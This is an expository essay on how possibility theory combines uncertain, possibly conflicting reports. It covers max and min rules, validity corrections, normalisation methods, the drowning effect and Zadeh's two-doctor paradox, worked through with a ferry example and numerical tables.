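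One of Prakken's own results is hard to accept. Albert testifies that he saw a suspect in an Amsterdam park at 9.00, and Bill that he saw the suspect at the city's Central Station at 10.30. Each statement implies that the suspect was in Amsterdam that morning. In Prakken's system the two statements do not combine to strengthen that conclusion, because the step from each sighting to "in Amsterdam" is deductive and only defeasible steps can combine. Prakken considers the intuition that they should combine mistaken. But the uncertainty lies in the sightings, and the conclusion is true if either one is correct. If each witness has an independent 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 84%, the same figure the product rule gives.

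In later work, Verheij accepts a probabilistic account of arguments, although Pollock rejected it. Pollock's main objection was that careful reasoning from many premises would become impossible, since 100 independent premises with a probability of 0.99 each have a joint probability of only 0.37. He pointed out that engineers readily calculate the size of a girder from 100 measurements. Verheij replies in *Arguments and Their Strength* that combining uncertain conclusions is not always legitimate. If one witness accuses one suspect and a second witness accuses another, there is some reason to believe each accusation but none to believe both.

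Verheij defines the strength of a reason as the probability of its conclusion given its premises. Adding a premise, such as a second person's testimony, can raise this probability, leave it unchanged or lower it. The ferry table shows all three cases, with the second person's testimony raising the probability from 0.60 to 0.69, leaving it at 0.60 or lowering it to 0.40.

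## How often the most confident of many sources is wrong

Sources sometimes misjudge their evidence, and the max rule favours overestimates. Suppose that several people read the same harbour log, which justifies a certainty of 0.6 that the ferry sailed. Each misreads it slightly and independently reports a level between 0.4 and 0.8, with all levels in that range equally likely. The average of the reports stays near 0.6 however many readers there are, but the highest of n reports is on average 0.4 + 0.4 × n/(n + 1).

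| Number of readers | Expected average report | Expected highest report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The max rule's result rises from 0.60 to 0.80, even though nobody has learned anything that is not in the log. This is a selection effect, since the highest of many error-prone figures tends to be too high. Idempotence does not prevent it, because it only stops exact copies of a report from changing the result, and each of these readers adds a new error.

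### Validity

The harm this does depends on how often sources are confident of something false. In *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion*, the statistician Leonardo Cella works with sources that meet a standard called validity. A source is valid if, for every α between 0 and 1, it gives the true state a possibility of α or less in at most a fraction α of cases:

P(π(true state) ≤ α) ≤ α.

The probability refers to repeated use of the source on fresh data, and the condition must hold whichever state is true. A source that is certain of a false claim to degree 0.95 has to give the true state a possibility of 0.05 or less. A valid source therefore makes this mistake at most 5% of the time.

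The max rule does not preserve validity. Suppose that ten people watch the harbour. On evenings when the ferry stays in port, each of them has a 1 in 20 chance of mistaking another ship for it and reporting with certainty 0.95 that it sailed. Otherwise they see nothing and report complete ignorance, giving both "sailed" and "stayed" a possibility of 1. Each watcher's reports are valid, but if their mistakes are independent, at least one watcher is wrong on about 40% of these evenings (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the max rule then makes "sailed" certain to degree 0.95. If no two watchers ever make a mistake on the same evening, this happens on 50% of them.

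| Number of watchers | Mistakes always coincide | Mistakes are independent | Mistakes never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |

These are percentages of the evenings when the ferry stayed in port. The share of confident results that are wrong also depends on how often the ferry sails. Suppose each watcher independently has a 50% chance of seeing it leave when it sails, and reports 0.95 after seeing it. If it sails on 90 evenings in 100, the max rule gives "sailed" 0.95 correctly on about 90 evenings and wrongly on about 4, so about 4% of the confident results are wrong. If it sails on only 10 evenings in 100, about 10 confident results are correct and 36 are wrong, so 78% are wrong. Validity limits false alarms without requiring a starting probability, but without that probability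 a listener cannot work out how far to trust a particular alarm.

### Correcting the min rule

Cella restores validity in three steps:

1. Combine the sources' possibility distributions with the chosen rule.
2. Replace each combined possibility t with the probability that the true state would get a combined possibility of t or less, or with an upper bound on that probability.
3. Divide all the results by the highest one, so that the highest becomes 1.

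Suppose the min rule combines K independent sources. In the worst case that validity allows, each source gives the true state a possibility above t with probability 1 − t. All K sources do so with probability (1 − t)ᴷ, so the lowest possibility is t or less with probability 1 − (1 − t)ᴷ. The correction therefore lowers a certainty of c = 1 − t to cᴷ. If the most confident of ten sources reports a certainty of 0.95, the corrected level is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

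A listener who does not know how the sources depend on one another can use a cruder bound. The probability that at least one of K events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is Kt here. The possibility t therefore becomes Kt, capped at 1, and the certainty c becomes 1 − K(1 − c), or 0 if that is negative. With ten sources and a highest report of 0.95, the new certainty is 0.50. The bound is exact for the watchers whose mistakes never coincide, so no multiplier smaller than K is safe.

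The third step can only lower these figures. It divides every possibility by the highest one, which is at most 1, so it never lowers a possibility, and a claim loses certainty when its negation becomes more possible. For example, if the highest corrected possibility is 0.8, a negation with possibility 0.40 rises to 0.50, and the claim's certainty falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The step preserves validity because raising the possibility of the true state cannot make it fall below α more often. When the sources do not contradict one another, as with the watchers, some state already has possibility 1 and the step changes nothing.

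The correction lowers certainty considerably on a yes/no question. With it, the two ferry reports of 0.8 and 0.6 give a combined certainty of 0.64 if the sources are independent and 0.60 if their relation is unknown. Consulting the second source lowers the certainty even though it agrees with the first, because the formula uses only the highest level and the number of sources. A listener who decided in advance to rely on the first source could have kept 0.8. The listener can also leave a source out of the count if it never reports anything, since it cannot mislead. But a source that might have been confidently wrong has to count even if it was silent this time.

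Knowing that the sources are independent barely lowers the certainty level that the most confident one must report. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, calculate how low the smallest p-value must be under different assumptions about dependence. Translated into certainty levels, a corrected result of 0.95 from ten sources requires a highest report of 0.9949 if they are independent and 0.995 if their dependence is unknown. If all ten are copies of one source, 0.95 is enough.

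### Possibilities as p-values

Chen and colleagues write about p-values, which measure how compatible data are with a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the p-value is α or less with probability at most α. The possibility a valid source assigns to a state therefore behaves like a p-value for the hypothesis that this state is the true one. The min rule selects the smallest p-value, and multiplying it by K is the Bonferroni correction. Unlike a set of p-values, a possibility distribution must give some state a degree of 1, which is why Cella's third step is needed.

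Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, credit Rüschendorf and Meng with proving that twice the average of several p-values is always a valid p-value, however many there are and however they depend on each other. The average itself is not always valid. Suppose two valid sources give the true state possibilities of u and 0.1 − u in 10% of cases, and agree on a value above 0.1 in all others. Their average is then exactly 0.05 in 10% of cases, twice as often as validity allows.

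We can show why doubling is enough by fixing α and giving each source a score of 2 − 2π/α, where π is the possibility it gives the true state, or a score of 0 if π exceeds α. The expected score of a valid source is at most α. The same is true of the average score across sources, because dependence between sources does not affect the expectation of an average. If twice the average possibility is α or less, the average score is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most α, because the average score is non-negative and its expectation is at most α. This argument does not depend on the number of sources, whereas the min rule's multiplier grows with every source.

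The table applies the corrections to ten sources. A silent source gives every state a possibility of 1.

| Method | One report of 0.95, nine silent sources | Ten reports of 0.6 | Ten reports of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max rule, uncorrected | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Min rule, independent sources | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Min rule, unknown dependence | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average possibility, independent sources | 0.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
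| Average possibility, unknown dependence | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Product rule, independent sources | 0.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

Averaging works well when many sources agree, but it dilutes a single confident report when the other sources are silent. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) describes twice the average p-value as quite conservative, and often less able to detect a false hypothesis than the Bonferroni correction unless the p-values are very highly correlated.

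The middle column differs sharply from the earlier calculation, in which the product rule turned ten reports of 0.6 into a certainty of 0.9999. That calculation assumed that a source never reports a falsehood. A source that is merely valid may give a falsehood a certainty of 0.6 or more in 40% of cases, so each report is weak evidence. The average does better than the product on these reports because ten values drawn evenly from 0 to 1 seldom average 0.4 or less. Their product is often that small, because one or two low values are enough to reduce it.

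Cella proves that no constant multiplier can make the product valid under every kind of dependence. With ten copies of one source, the product is 0.05 or less whenever the source gives the true state 0.74 or less, which can happen in 74% of cases. Multiplying the geometric average by 2 for two sources, or by e (about 2.72) for three or more, makes it valid under every kind of dependence. If the sources are known to be independent, the product and the geometric average give the same results after correction, because they rank the states in the same order.

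Cella advises against the rule that adds certainty levels and caps the total at 1. Before correction, it can give the true state a possibility of 0 in half of all cases with two independent valid sources, and in 96% of cases with four. The corrected distribution is then almost flat and gives little information about the true state.

### Using a lower rank

A listener can also use, say, the third most confident source instead of the most confident. Lin (2026), in *Exact grid-free confidence-region computation from dependent p-value functions under arbitrary dependence*, examines a rule of this kind that goes back to Rüger. It multiplies the kth lowest of K possibilities by K/k. On average, at most Kt of the sources give the true state a possibility of t or less, so by Markov's inequality the probability that at least k of them do so is at most Kt/k. The rule becomes the corrected min rule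 when k = 1 and the disjunctive rule when k = K. The disjunctive rule needs no correction because the highest possibility can be low only if every source's is.

Lin simulated 20 estimates of one number, with equally correlated normal errors, 20,000 times at each of five correlations. The aim was an interval that contains the true number at least 95% of the time. A single estimate gave an interval of length 0.86.

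| Correlation between estimates | Corrected min rule | Tenth-lowest possibility, doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 0.98 |

On a yes/no question, the corrected certainty is never higher than the highest report. With numerical estimates, however, the corrected min rule improved on a single source at low and moderate correlations, because different estimates rule out different numbers and combining them leaves a shorter range even after the correction. At a correlation of 0.9, further estimates added little information, and both rules did worse than a single estimate. Intervals from Fisher's method, which is the product with the correction for independent sources, contained the true number only 77% of the time at that correlation.

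The Simes method takes the lowest result over all values of k. It gives 0.60 for ten reports of 0.6, the same as the max rule, and 0.50 for one report of 0.95 among nine silent sources. Chen and colleagues prove that, within two broad classes of methods, only this one and a method based on the Cauchy distribution need the same threshold for independent sources as for exact copies. This is useful to a listener who cannot tell whether the sources are independent or copies. A guarantee against every kind of dependence would still require a further multiplier of 2.93 for ten sources.

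### Two illustrations

Cella first considers three independent studies of an unknown rate, with 3, 6 and 9 observations and estimates of 1.66, 0.91 and 0.78. Averaging the three possibility distributions and correcting for independence gives a valid result. A standard large-sample approximation gives a narrower result, but it assigned low possibilities to the true value too often in 10,000 simulated repetitions with a true rate of 0.8. Plain averaging weights the studies equally, although the largest has three times the observations of the smallest. Weighting each study by its precision kept the result valid and shortened the average 90% interval from 1.26 to 0.83.

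In the second illustration, a single analyst produces several possibility distributions while estimating the median of one variable at a given value of another. The analyst splits the data at random, fits a curve to one half and uses the other half to construct a distribution. With 20 observations, ten random splits produced very different distributions, and averaging them gave a more stable answer. Such distributions are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probabilities, so the analyst can use a sharper correction than doubling the plain average. The analyst averages the first distribution, the first two, the first three and so on, then takes the lowest of these running averages for each state and doubles it. For possibilities of 0.2 and 0.4, in that order, the result is 0.4, whereas doubling the plain average gives 0.6. In the opposite order both methods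 give 0.6, so the analyst must not choose the order after seeing the values.

With 500 observations the ten distributions were nearly alike, and the corrections for the min rule, the product and both averages outweighed the gain from combining the distributions. The disjunctive rule did better than all of them, although textbooks reserve it for cases where some source may be unreliable, and a single split did better still. In *Possibilistic Inferential Models for Post-Selection Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Lin (2025) likewise uses the disjunctive rule across splits as a conservative check on stability, and relies on a single split for short intervals.

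### Error rates and constraints

The derivation of the max rule assumed that every report is a true constraint, and the highest of several true lower bounds is true however many there are. But a valid source's constraint at level 0.95 may be false 5% of the time, and the chance that ten such constraints are all true can be much lower than the chance that any one of them is. The min rule doesn't account for this because it treats the sources' failures as overlapping, although observers in different places have no reason to make their mistakes together.

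The corrections are meaningless on the ordinal reading, because a label such as "rather certain" can't be raised to the tenth power. The criticism is weaker there but still applies, because the more error-prone sources a listener consults, the more likely it is that one of them will call a falsehood "almost certain". The listener can't calculate how much to discount the highest label, but can use a lower-ranked one instead, such as the median, which is also unaffected by any relabelling that preserves the order.

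Even when the levels have error rates, the listener needs to know how many sources there were. If watchers come forward only when they think they have seen the ferry, the same report of 0.95 could come from the only person at the harbour or from one of ten. Assuming independent errors, the corrected certainty is 0.95 in the first case and 0.60 in the second.

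## What happens when confident sources disagree

Sources that misjudge their evidence sometimes contradict one another. Suppose one source is certain to degree 0.8 that the ferry sailed, and another is certain to degree 0.6 that it did not. With the states in the order (sailed, did not sail), their distributions are (1, 0.2) and (0.4, 1), and the min rule combines them into (0.4, 0.2). Neither state is now fully possible, although one of them must be true. The highest remaining possibility is 0.4, so the inconsistency degree is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

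On a yes/no question, the inconsistency degree equals the certainty level of the less confident side. If the second source had been certain only to degree 0.1, the inconsistency degree would have been 0.1, however confident the first source was.

Certainty levels calculated directly from (0.4, 0.2) make little sense. "Sailed" gets 0.8 and "did not sail" gets 0.6, although a single distribution should never support both. The conflict also spreads to unrelated claims. Neither source knows whether the harbour café was open, so the highest possibility is 0.4 both among the states in which it was open and among those in which it was closed. "Open" and "closed" therefore each get a certainty of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. According to *Removing Partial Inconsistency in Valuation-Based Systems*, by de Campos and Moral, a partial inconsistency degrades all the information in a system this way unless normalisation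 removes it.

### Three ways to normalise

Normalisation makes the highest possibility 1 again, but there are several ways to do this. In the last column, α is the higher of the two opposed certainty levels and β is the lower.

| Method | Result | Certainty of "sailed" | General formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise only the highest value to 1 | (1, 0.2) | 0.8 | α |
| Divide every value by the highest | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (α − β)/(1 − β) |
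| Add the missing amount to every value | (1, 0.8) | 0.2 | α − β |

Raising only the highest value keeps the max rule's figure. It has the same effect as accepting only conclusions whose certainty is above the inconsistency degree, which is how possibilistic logic normally works. Lang and colleagues write that the more certain of two opposed claims "inhibits the other one". This is the only one of the three methods that suits the ordinal reading, because it requires knowing only which degree is highest. Its drawback is that a small change in the reports can change the certainty abruptly. Reports of 0.61 for and 0.60 against give "sailed" a certainty of 0.61, but if the first report drops to 0.60, the certainty falls to 0. For the original reports, division gives 0.025 and addition gives 0.01, so both approach 0 gradually.

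Division is the usual way to rescale numerical degrees, and it is part of the product rule. With one source on each side, the min rule and the product rule give the same result before rescaling, because each state has a possibility of 1 from one of the sources. The choice between them starts to matter when several sources take the same side.

Dubois, Grabisch and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the value of a candidate*, use addition in a hiring problem where four directors judge an applicant on six criteria. Some of the combined distributions had no value of 1, so they added the shortfall to every degree, which turns conflict into uncertainty. This assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, which they call questionable. Addition can also make a state possible again after a source has excluded it. If the second source were fully certain that the ferry did not sail, the min rule would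 give (0, 0.2) and addition would give (0.8, 1), so "did not sail" would be certain only to degree 0.2. Dubois and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this by leaving degrees of 0 unchanged.

Belief functions help explain the three methods. The distribution (0.4, 0.2) corresponds to a weight of 0.2 on "sailed", 0.2 on the set of both states and 0.6 on the empty set. *Generalizing the Dempster-Shafer Theory to Fuzzy Sets* (2013) interprets a distribution's shortfall from 1 as weight on the empty set. Raising the highest value moves all 0.6 to "sailed". Division shares it in proportion between the other two weights, which rise from 0.2 to 0.5 each. Addition moves it to the set of both states, where it represents ignorance.

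*Normalization and the Representation of Nonmonotonic Knowledge in the Theory of Evidence* (2013) describes the same choice for belief functions in general. Dempster's rule, the standard method of combining them, distributes the conflicting weight proportionally, while Ronald Yager's rule assigns all of it to the set of all states. The choice depends on how the listener interprets the disagreement. If it shows only that the less confident source was wrong, there is no reason to lower the other's 0.8, but 0.2 is more reasonable if it casts doubt on both sources.

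When the opposed levels are equal, the three methods give the same result. Two sources at 0.7, one on each side, give (0.3, 0.3), which each method changes to (1, 1). Neither claim then has any certainty, just as if the listener had heard nothing about the ferry. Only the inconsistency degree of 0.7 shows that two confident sources contradict each other, so a listener who normalises should record it separately.

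### One source against ten

Now suppose ten sources, instead of one, are certain to degree 0.6 that the ferry did not sail. The min rule still gives "sailed" a possibility of 0.4 and "did not sail" a possibility of 0.2, so the single source at 0.8 outweighs all ten.

To compare this with pooling, the table again uses certainty levels as probabilities, so a source with certainty 0.6 against "sailed" gives it a probability of 0.4.

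| Method | One source against | Ten sources against |
|---|---|---|
| Min rule, highest value raised | 0.80 certain it sailed | 0.80 certain it sailed |
| Min rule with division | 0.50 certain it sailed | 0.50 certain it sailed |
| Product rule | 0.50 certain it sailed | 0.9995 certain it did not |
| Linear pooling | 0.60 probability it sailed | 0.44 probability it sailed |
| Geometric pooling | 0.62 probability it sailed | 0.44 probability it sailed |
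| Multiplicative pooling | 0.73 probability it sailed | 0.06 probability it sailed |

Under multiplicative pooling, each opponent multiplies the first source's odds of 4 by 2/3, so four opponents are enough to make "did not sail" more probable. Linear pooling moves towards the majority more slowly, and its result cannot fall below 0.4, the probability of sailing that each opponent gives.

Suppose one source is certain to degree 0.8 that the ferry sailed, and ten are certain to degree 0.6 that it did not. The min rule favours "sailed" however many opponents there are. This is right if the ten all repeat one person, in which case the correct Bayesian probability that the ferry sailed is 0.73. It is a serious mistake if they watched the harbour independently. If all eleven sources are valid, each is certain of a falsehood to degree 0.6 or more in at most 40% of cases, and to degree 0.8 or more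 in at most 20%. If the ferry sailed, the chance that all ten opponents would be this wrong is therefore at most 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. If it did not sail, only the first source is wrong, which can happen in up to one case in five.

The max rule uses only certainty levels and has no information about where they came from, so it treats a repeated rumour the same way as agreement among independent witnesses. In both cases, the combined certainty is the highest level that any one source gives.

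### How a conflict drowns other claims

Ignoring conclusions at or below the inconsistency degree often works well. In an example from Lang and colleagues, the claim that some hostages will be freed has certainty 0.8, and the claim that Peter will be elected if they are freed has certainty 0.6. The claim that Peter will be caught up in a scandal has certainty 0.3, and the claim that he will lose the election if that happens has certainty 0.9. Together the four claims are contradictory, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. But the inconsistency degree is only 0.3, the certainty of the weakest claim. The conclusion that Peter will be elected has certainty 0.6, so it stands.

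The same threshold can remove claims that no source disputes. In an example adapted from Benferhat and colleagues, the first source is certain to degree 0.6 that the ferry did not sail, and the second is certain to degree 0.7 that it did. Both are certain to degree 0.5 that the café was open.

| State | First source | Second source | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailed, café open | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
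| Sailed, café closed | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Did not sail, café open | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Did not sail, café closed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The inconsistency degree is 0.6. Raising the highest values to 1 makes "sailed" certain to degree 0.7 but leaves "the café was open" with a certainty of 0, although both sources support it. Researchers call this the drowning effect. The other two normalisations also give the café claim a certainty of 0, because the first two states have the same combined possibility and all three methods treat equal degrees alike. If both sources had been certain about the café to degree 0.65 instead of 0.5, the claim would have been above the inconsistency degree and kept some certainty.

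This happens because a state's possibility under each source depends only on the most certain claim that the state violates. The first source therefore gives every state in which the ferry sailed a possibility of 0.4, whether or not the café was open. Once the listener decides that the ferry sailed, the first source's opinion about the café has no effect. The second source alone would have ranked the open café higher, but the combined possibility cannot exceed the first source's 0.4, so that difference is lost too.

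The product rule preserves the claim that the café is open. It gives the four states 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.15, so after division by the largest value, the claim has a certainty of 0.5. But the product rule doesn't always help. Benferhat and colleagues describe one source that is certain to degree 0.9 that A or B is true, and to degree 0.5 that each is true. A second source is certain to degree 0.9 that at least one of them is false, and to degree 0.5 that each is false. Both sources also support an unrelated claim C to degree 0.1. The inconsistency degree is 0.5 under the max rule and 0.75 under the product rule, and C is lost under both.

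In the worst case, two fully certain sources contradict each other. Every state then has a possibility of 0, and no normalisation, by division or otherwise, can recover any information. Adding another report that is fully certain the café is open makes no difference.

Suppose that, in the first example, the source that believes in the sailing had left the café out of its report and the other source had not. The combined result would then have been exactly the first source's report. Benferhat and colleagues compare this with a fairness requirement from work on merging ungraded claims, under which neither of two conflicting sources should have its whole report accepted. They conclude that the requirement is unsuitable for graded reports, because there can be a good reason to favour the more certain source. That is a fair defence of choosing 0.7 over 0.6 on the sailing, but it doesn't justify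 discarding what the less certain source said about the café.

### Why the order of combination can matter

Under the min rule, the order of the reports makes no difference as long as the listener keeps all of them. It starts to matter when the listener cleans up the result after each step. Benferhat and colleagues show this with three sources, which again can report on the ferry and the café:

- The first is certain to degree 0.8 that the ferry sailed.
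- The second is certain to degree 0.5 that it did not, and to degree 0.4 that the café was open.
- The third is certain to degree 0.3 that the café was open.

Suppose the listener merges two reports, keeps only the claims whose certainty is above the inconsistency degree, and treats them as fully certain when the remaining report arrives.

| Order of combination | Accepted claims |
|---|---|
| All three at once | The ferry sailed |
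| First and second, then third | The ferry sailed; the café was open |
| Second and third, then first | The ferry did not sail; the café was open |

In the second row, the conflict between the first two sources removes the second source's claim about the café, but the third source then supplies it again. In the third row, the second and third sources do not conflict, so all their claims are kept and become fully certain. The certainty of "did not sail" has therefore risen from 0.5 to 1 by the time the first source reports, and it overrides that source's claim, which has a certainty of 0.8.

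Keeping the original levels prevents the reversal about the ferry, but the order of the reports still determines whether the café claim survives. If the third report arrives last, the earlier conflict is no longer in the record and cannot drown the claim. If all the reports arrive together, the café claim is drowned because its level of 0.4 is below the inconsistency degree of 0.5.

Normalising after every step can also make a repeated report count twice. Suppose that, in the original clash of 0.8 for and 0.6 against, the source at 0.6 repeats its report. With division, the first two reports give (1, 0.5). Combining this with (0.4, 1) gives (0.4, 0.5), which a second division turns into (0.8, 1). The listener is now certain to degree 0.2 that the ferry did not sail, although no new evidence has arrived. With addition the reversal is larger, and "did not sail" reaches 0.4. Taking minima and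 rescaling after every report is not idempotent, although the min rule alone is. A listener can avoid the problem by storing the unnormalised (0.4, 0.2) and normalising only when an answer is needed.

### Conflict between probability bounds

If certainty levels are lower bounds on probability, some opposed reports are compatible. A source that is certain of "sailed" to degree α requires its probability to be at least α, and one that is certain of "did not sail" to degree β requires the probability of "sailed" to be at most 1 − β. Some probability satisfies both if and only if α + β ≤ 1. Miranda and colleagues give the general condition, which Dubois and Prade proved in 1992. Two possibility distributions share at least one probability function exactly when, for every claim A,

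Π₁(A) + Π₂(not A) ≥ 1.

The reports of 0.8 and 0.6 fail this test, since no probability is both at least 0.8 and at most 0.4. Someone who accepted both would pay 0.8 for a ticket on "sailed" and 0.6 for a ticket on "did not sail". The tickets cost 1.4 together, and exactly one of them wins and pays 1, so the buyer is sure to lose 0.4.

Reports of 0.5 for and 0.4 against pass the test. Together they put the probability of "sailed" between 0.5 and 0.6, which is a narrow range. The min rule gives (0.6, 0.5) and an inconsistency degree of 0.4, so under that rule the reports conflict substantially. Dividing both values by 0.6 gives (1, 0.83), which makes "sailed" certain to degree 0.17 and allows any probability from 0.17 to 1.

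| Method | Certainty of "sailed" | Probabilities allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection of the bounds | | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Min rule, highest value raised | 0.50 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Min rule with division | 0.17 | 0.17 to 1 |
| Min rule with addition | 0.10 | 0.1 to 1 |

No possibility distribution can represent the interval from 0.5 to 0.6. Raising the highest value comes closest of the three methods because it keeps the correct lower bound of 0.5. The other two weaken that bound to resolve a conflict that does not exist when the values are read numerically.

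The loss is greatest when both levels are 0.5. Miranda and colleagues note that only one probability function then fits both reports, the one that gives each state a probability of one half. Possibility theory instead returns (1, 1), which represents complete ignorance because it allows every probability from 0 to 1.

Sources can also disagree without producing an inconsistency. In a medical example from Miranda and colleagues, two physicians assess whether a child is dyslexic, is hyperactive or has neither problem. Their possibility distributions, in that order, are (1, 0.5, 0.2) and (1, 0.3, 0.4). Both consider dyslexia fully possible, but they rank the other two options differently. The min rule gives (1, 0.3, 0.2), so dyslexia is certain to degree 0.7. However, the physicians' bounds together guarantee it a probability of only 0.6, because the second physician allows the other two options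 a joint probability of 0.4. Probabilities of 0.3 for hyperactivity and 0.1 for no problem fit both reports. The min rule therefore makes the result too precise here, whereas normalisation made it too vague in the clash between 0.5 and 0.4.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Zadeh devised the best-known example of conflicting evidence as an objection to Dempster's rule. A patient has meningitis, a concussion or a brain tumour. One doctor gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. Each gives the other's preferred diagnosis a probability of 0.

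Dempster's rule multiplies the weights of each pair of sets, one from each source, and assigns the product to the states the two sets share. It discards the pairs that share no state and rescales the rest. Meningitis from the first doctor and concussion from the second have a product of 0.9801, and the two pairs that combine one of these with a tumour have 0.0099 each. The rule discards all three pairs as contradictory, a total of 0.9999. The only remaining pair is tumour with tumour, whose product of 0.0001 rescales to 1. The rule therefore treats a tumour as certain, although both doctors considered it very unlikely.

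Multiplicative pooling gives the same result, because Dempster's rule reduces to it when all the weight is on single states. Geometric pooling does too, since a probability of 0 from any one source eliminates a diagnosis. Linear pooling gives meningitis and concussion 0.495 each and a tumour 0.01.

The min rule has the same problem. If we rescale each doctor's figures so that the highest is 1 and read them as possibilities, the distributions for (meningitis, concussion, tumour) are (1, 0, 0.01) and (0, 1, 0.01). Their minimum is (0, 0, 0.01), so the inconsistency degree is 0.99. Dividing by the highest value, or replacing it with 1, gives (0, 0, 1) and makes the tumour certain to degree 1. Only adding the inconsistency degree to every value avoids this, giving (0.99, 0.99, 1) and a certainty of 0.01 for the tumour.

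This conclusion follows if both doctors are right about what they exclude, because the first has ruled out concussion and the second meningitis, leaving only a tumour. It is hard to accept because each doctor has also nearly ruled out a tumour, so it is much more likely that one of them was wrong to exclude a diagnosis completely. The table shows what happens if each doctor instead allows the other's preferred diagnosis a degree of 0.001, reducing the probability of their own to 0.989.

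| Method | Result for a tumour, other diagnosis at 0 | Result for a tumour, other diagnosis at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Geometric pooling | 1 | 0.14 |
| Multiplicative pooling and Dempster's rule | 1 | 0.05 |
| Min rule, highest value raised | 1 | 0.999 |
| Min rule with division | 1 | 0.90 |
| Min rule with addition | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Disjunctive rule | 0 | 0 |

The first five rows, which come before the min rule with addition, differ in how much they depend on exact zeros. Multiplicative pooling reaches its strange conclusion only if the zeros are exact, and replacing them with 0.001 removes it. The min rule with division still gives that conclusion a certainty of 0.90, because it compares only the lowest degree for each diagnosis, and 0.01 is ten times 0.001. By this test, the possibilistic rule handles the example worse than the probabilistic one.

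The result also depends on how one interprets the doctors' figures. If the first doctor reports a certainty of 0.99 in meningitis and nothing else, minimum specificity gives both other diagnoses a possibility of 0.01. The two doctors' distributions are then (1, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 1, 0.01), whose minimum is 0.01 for every diagnosis. After normalisation, all three diagnoses are fully possible and none has any certainty. This avoids the false confidence in a tumour but loses the doctors' shared opinion that a tumour is unlikely.

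*Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (Bychkova, Bychkov and colleagues, 2025) argues that possibility theory solves the problem. It combines the doctors' possibilities by taking the minimum, and reports a possibility of 1 for both meningitis and concussion, 0.01 for a tumour, and no certainty for any diagnosis. The minimum does not give these figures. In the paper's description, the first doctor considers only meningitis and, very slightly, a tumour possible. That doctor therefore gives concussion a possibility of 0, so the combined value is also 0. Both diagnoses could have a combined possibility of 1 only if each doctor considered the other's diagnosis fully possible, and then there would be no conflict to resolve.

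The certainty levels are also wrong. Bychkova and colleagues combine them by taking the maximum. Each doctor is certain of one diagnosis to degree 0.99, so the maximum is 0.99 for both meningitis and concussion, not 0. Their worked example does not combine the doctors' opinions. It gives the first doctor's diagnosis a possibility and a certainty of 0.99 each, but a claim must have possibility 1 before it can have any certainty.

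The reported figures come from the disjunctive rule, which keeps the highest possibility for each diagnosis. It gives (1, 1, 0.01), so the combined certainty that the patient has either meningitis or a concussion is 0.99, with neither favoured. This sensible answer supports the recommendation of further tests, but it comes from giving up the min rule, and therefore the max rule for certainty levels, when the sources conflict.

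Belief functions offer similar solutions. *Toward a combination rule to deal with partial conflict and specificity* (2008) describes Zadeh's example as a problem of where to put the conflicting weight. Yager's rule leaves 0.0001 on a tumour and assigns 0.9999 to the set of all three diagnoses, which is almost complete ignorance. A rule by Dubois and Prade assigns the weight of each contradictory pair of sets to their union. "Meningitis or concussion" then gets 0.9801, and the two pairs that include a tumour get 0.0099 each. This rule keeps more of what the doctors said because it records which diagnoses are in dispute.

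### Reasoning with both sides of a contradiction

A listener may also keep both conflicting claims and prevent the conflict from affecting other claims. *Inconsistency Management from the Standpoint of Possibilistic Logic* (Dubois and Prade, 2015) describes a method that gives each claim two levels, one for the best support in its favour and one for the best support against it. Each level must come from claims that are consistent with one another. In the drowning example, "sailed" gets 0.7 for and 0.6 against, while "the café was open" gets 0.5 for and 0 against. Nothing contradicts the claim about the café, so the listener can accept it.

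Conclusions that use disputed premises need a further test. The listener accepts such a conclusion if the lowest level in favour of any premise exceeds the highest level against any premise. Suppose that "sailed" has 0.8 for and 0.5 against, and that "if the ferry sailed, the post arrived" has 0.6 for and 0 against. The argument that the post arrived succeeds because its lowest level in favour, 0.6, exceeds the highest level against, 0.5. Dubois and Prade report that all the conclusions that pass this test are jointly consistent. The test can also settle a minor dispute when the collection contains a larger one. In their example, a claim with 0.3 for and 0.2 against is accepted, although the inconsistency degree of the whole collection is 0.5.

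A second approach changes the underlying logic to a paraconsistent one, in which a contradiction does not imply every other claim. Dubois, Konieczny and Prade (2004), in *Quasi-possibilistic logic and its measures of information and conflict*, combined possibilistic logic with such a logic to handle conflicts between claims at the same certainty level. Jain and Basu (2026), in *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency*, use a paraconsistent logic with a symbol for "this claim is consistent". In this logic, a claim and its negation may both be true in the same state, and together they imply every other claim only if the claim is also marked as consistent.

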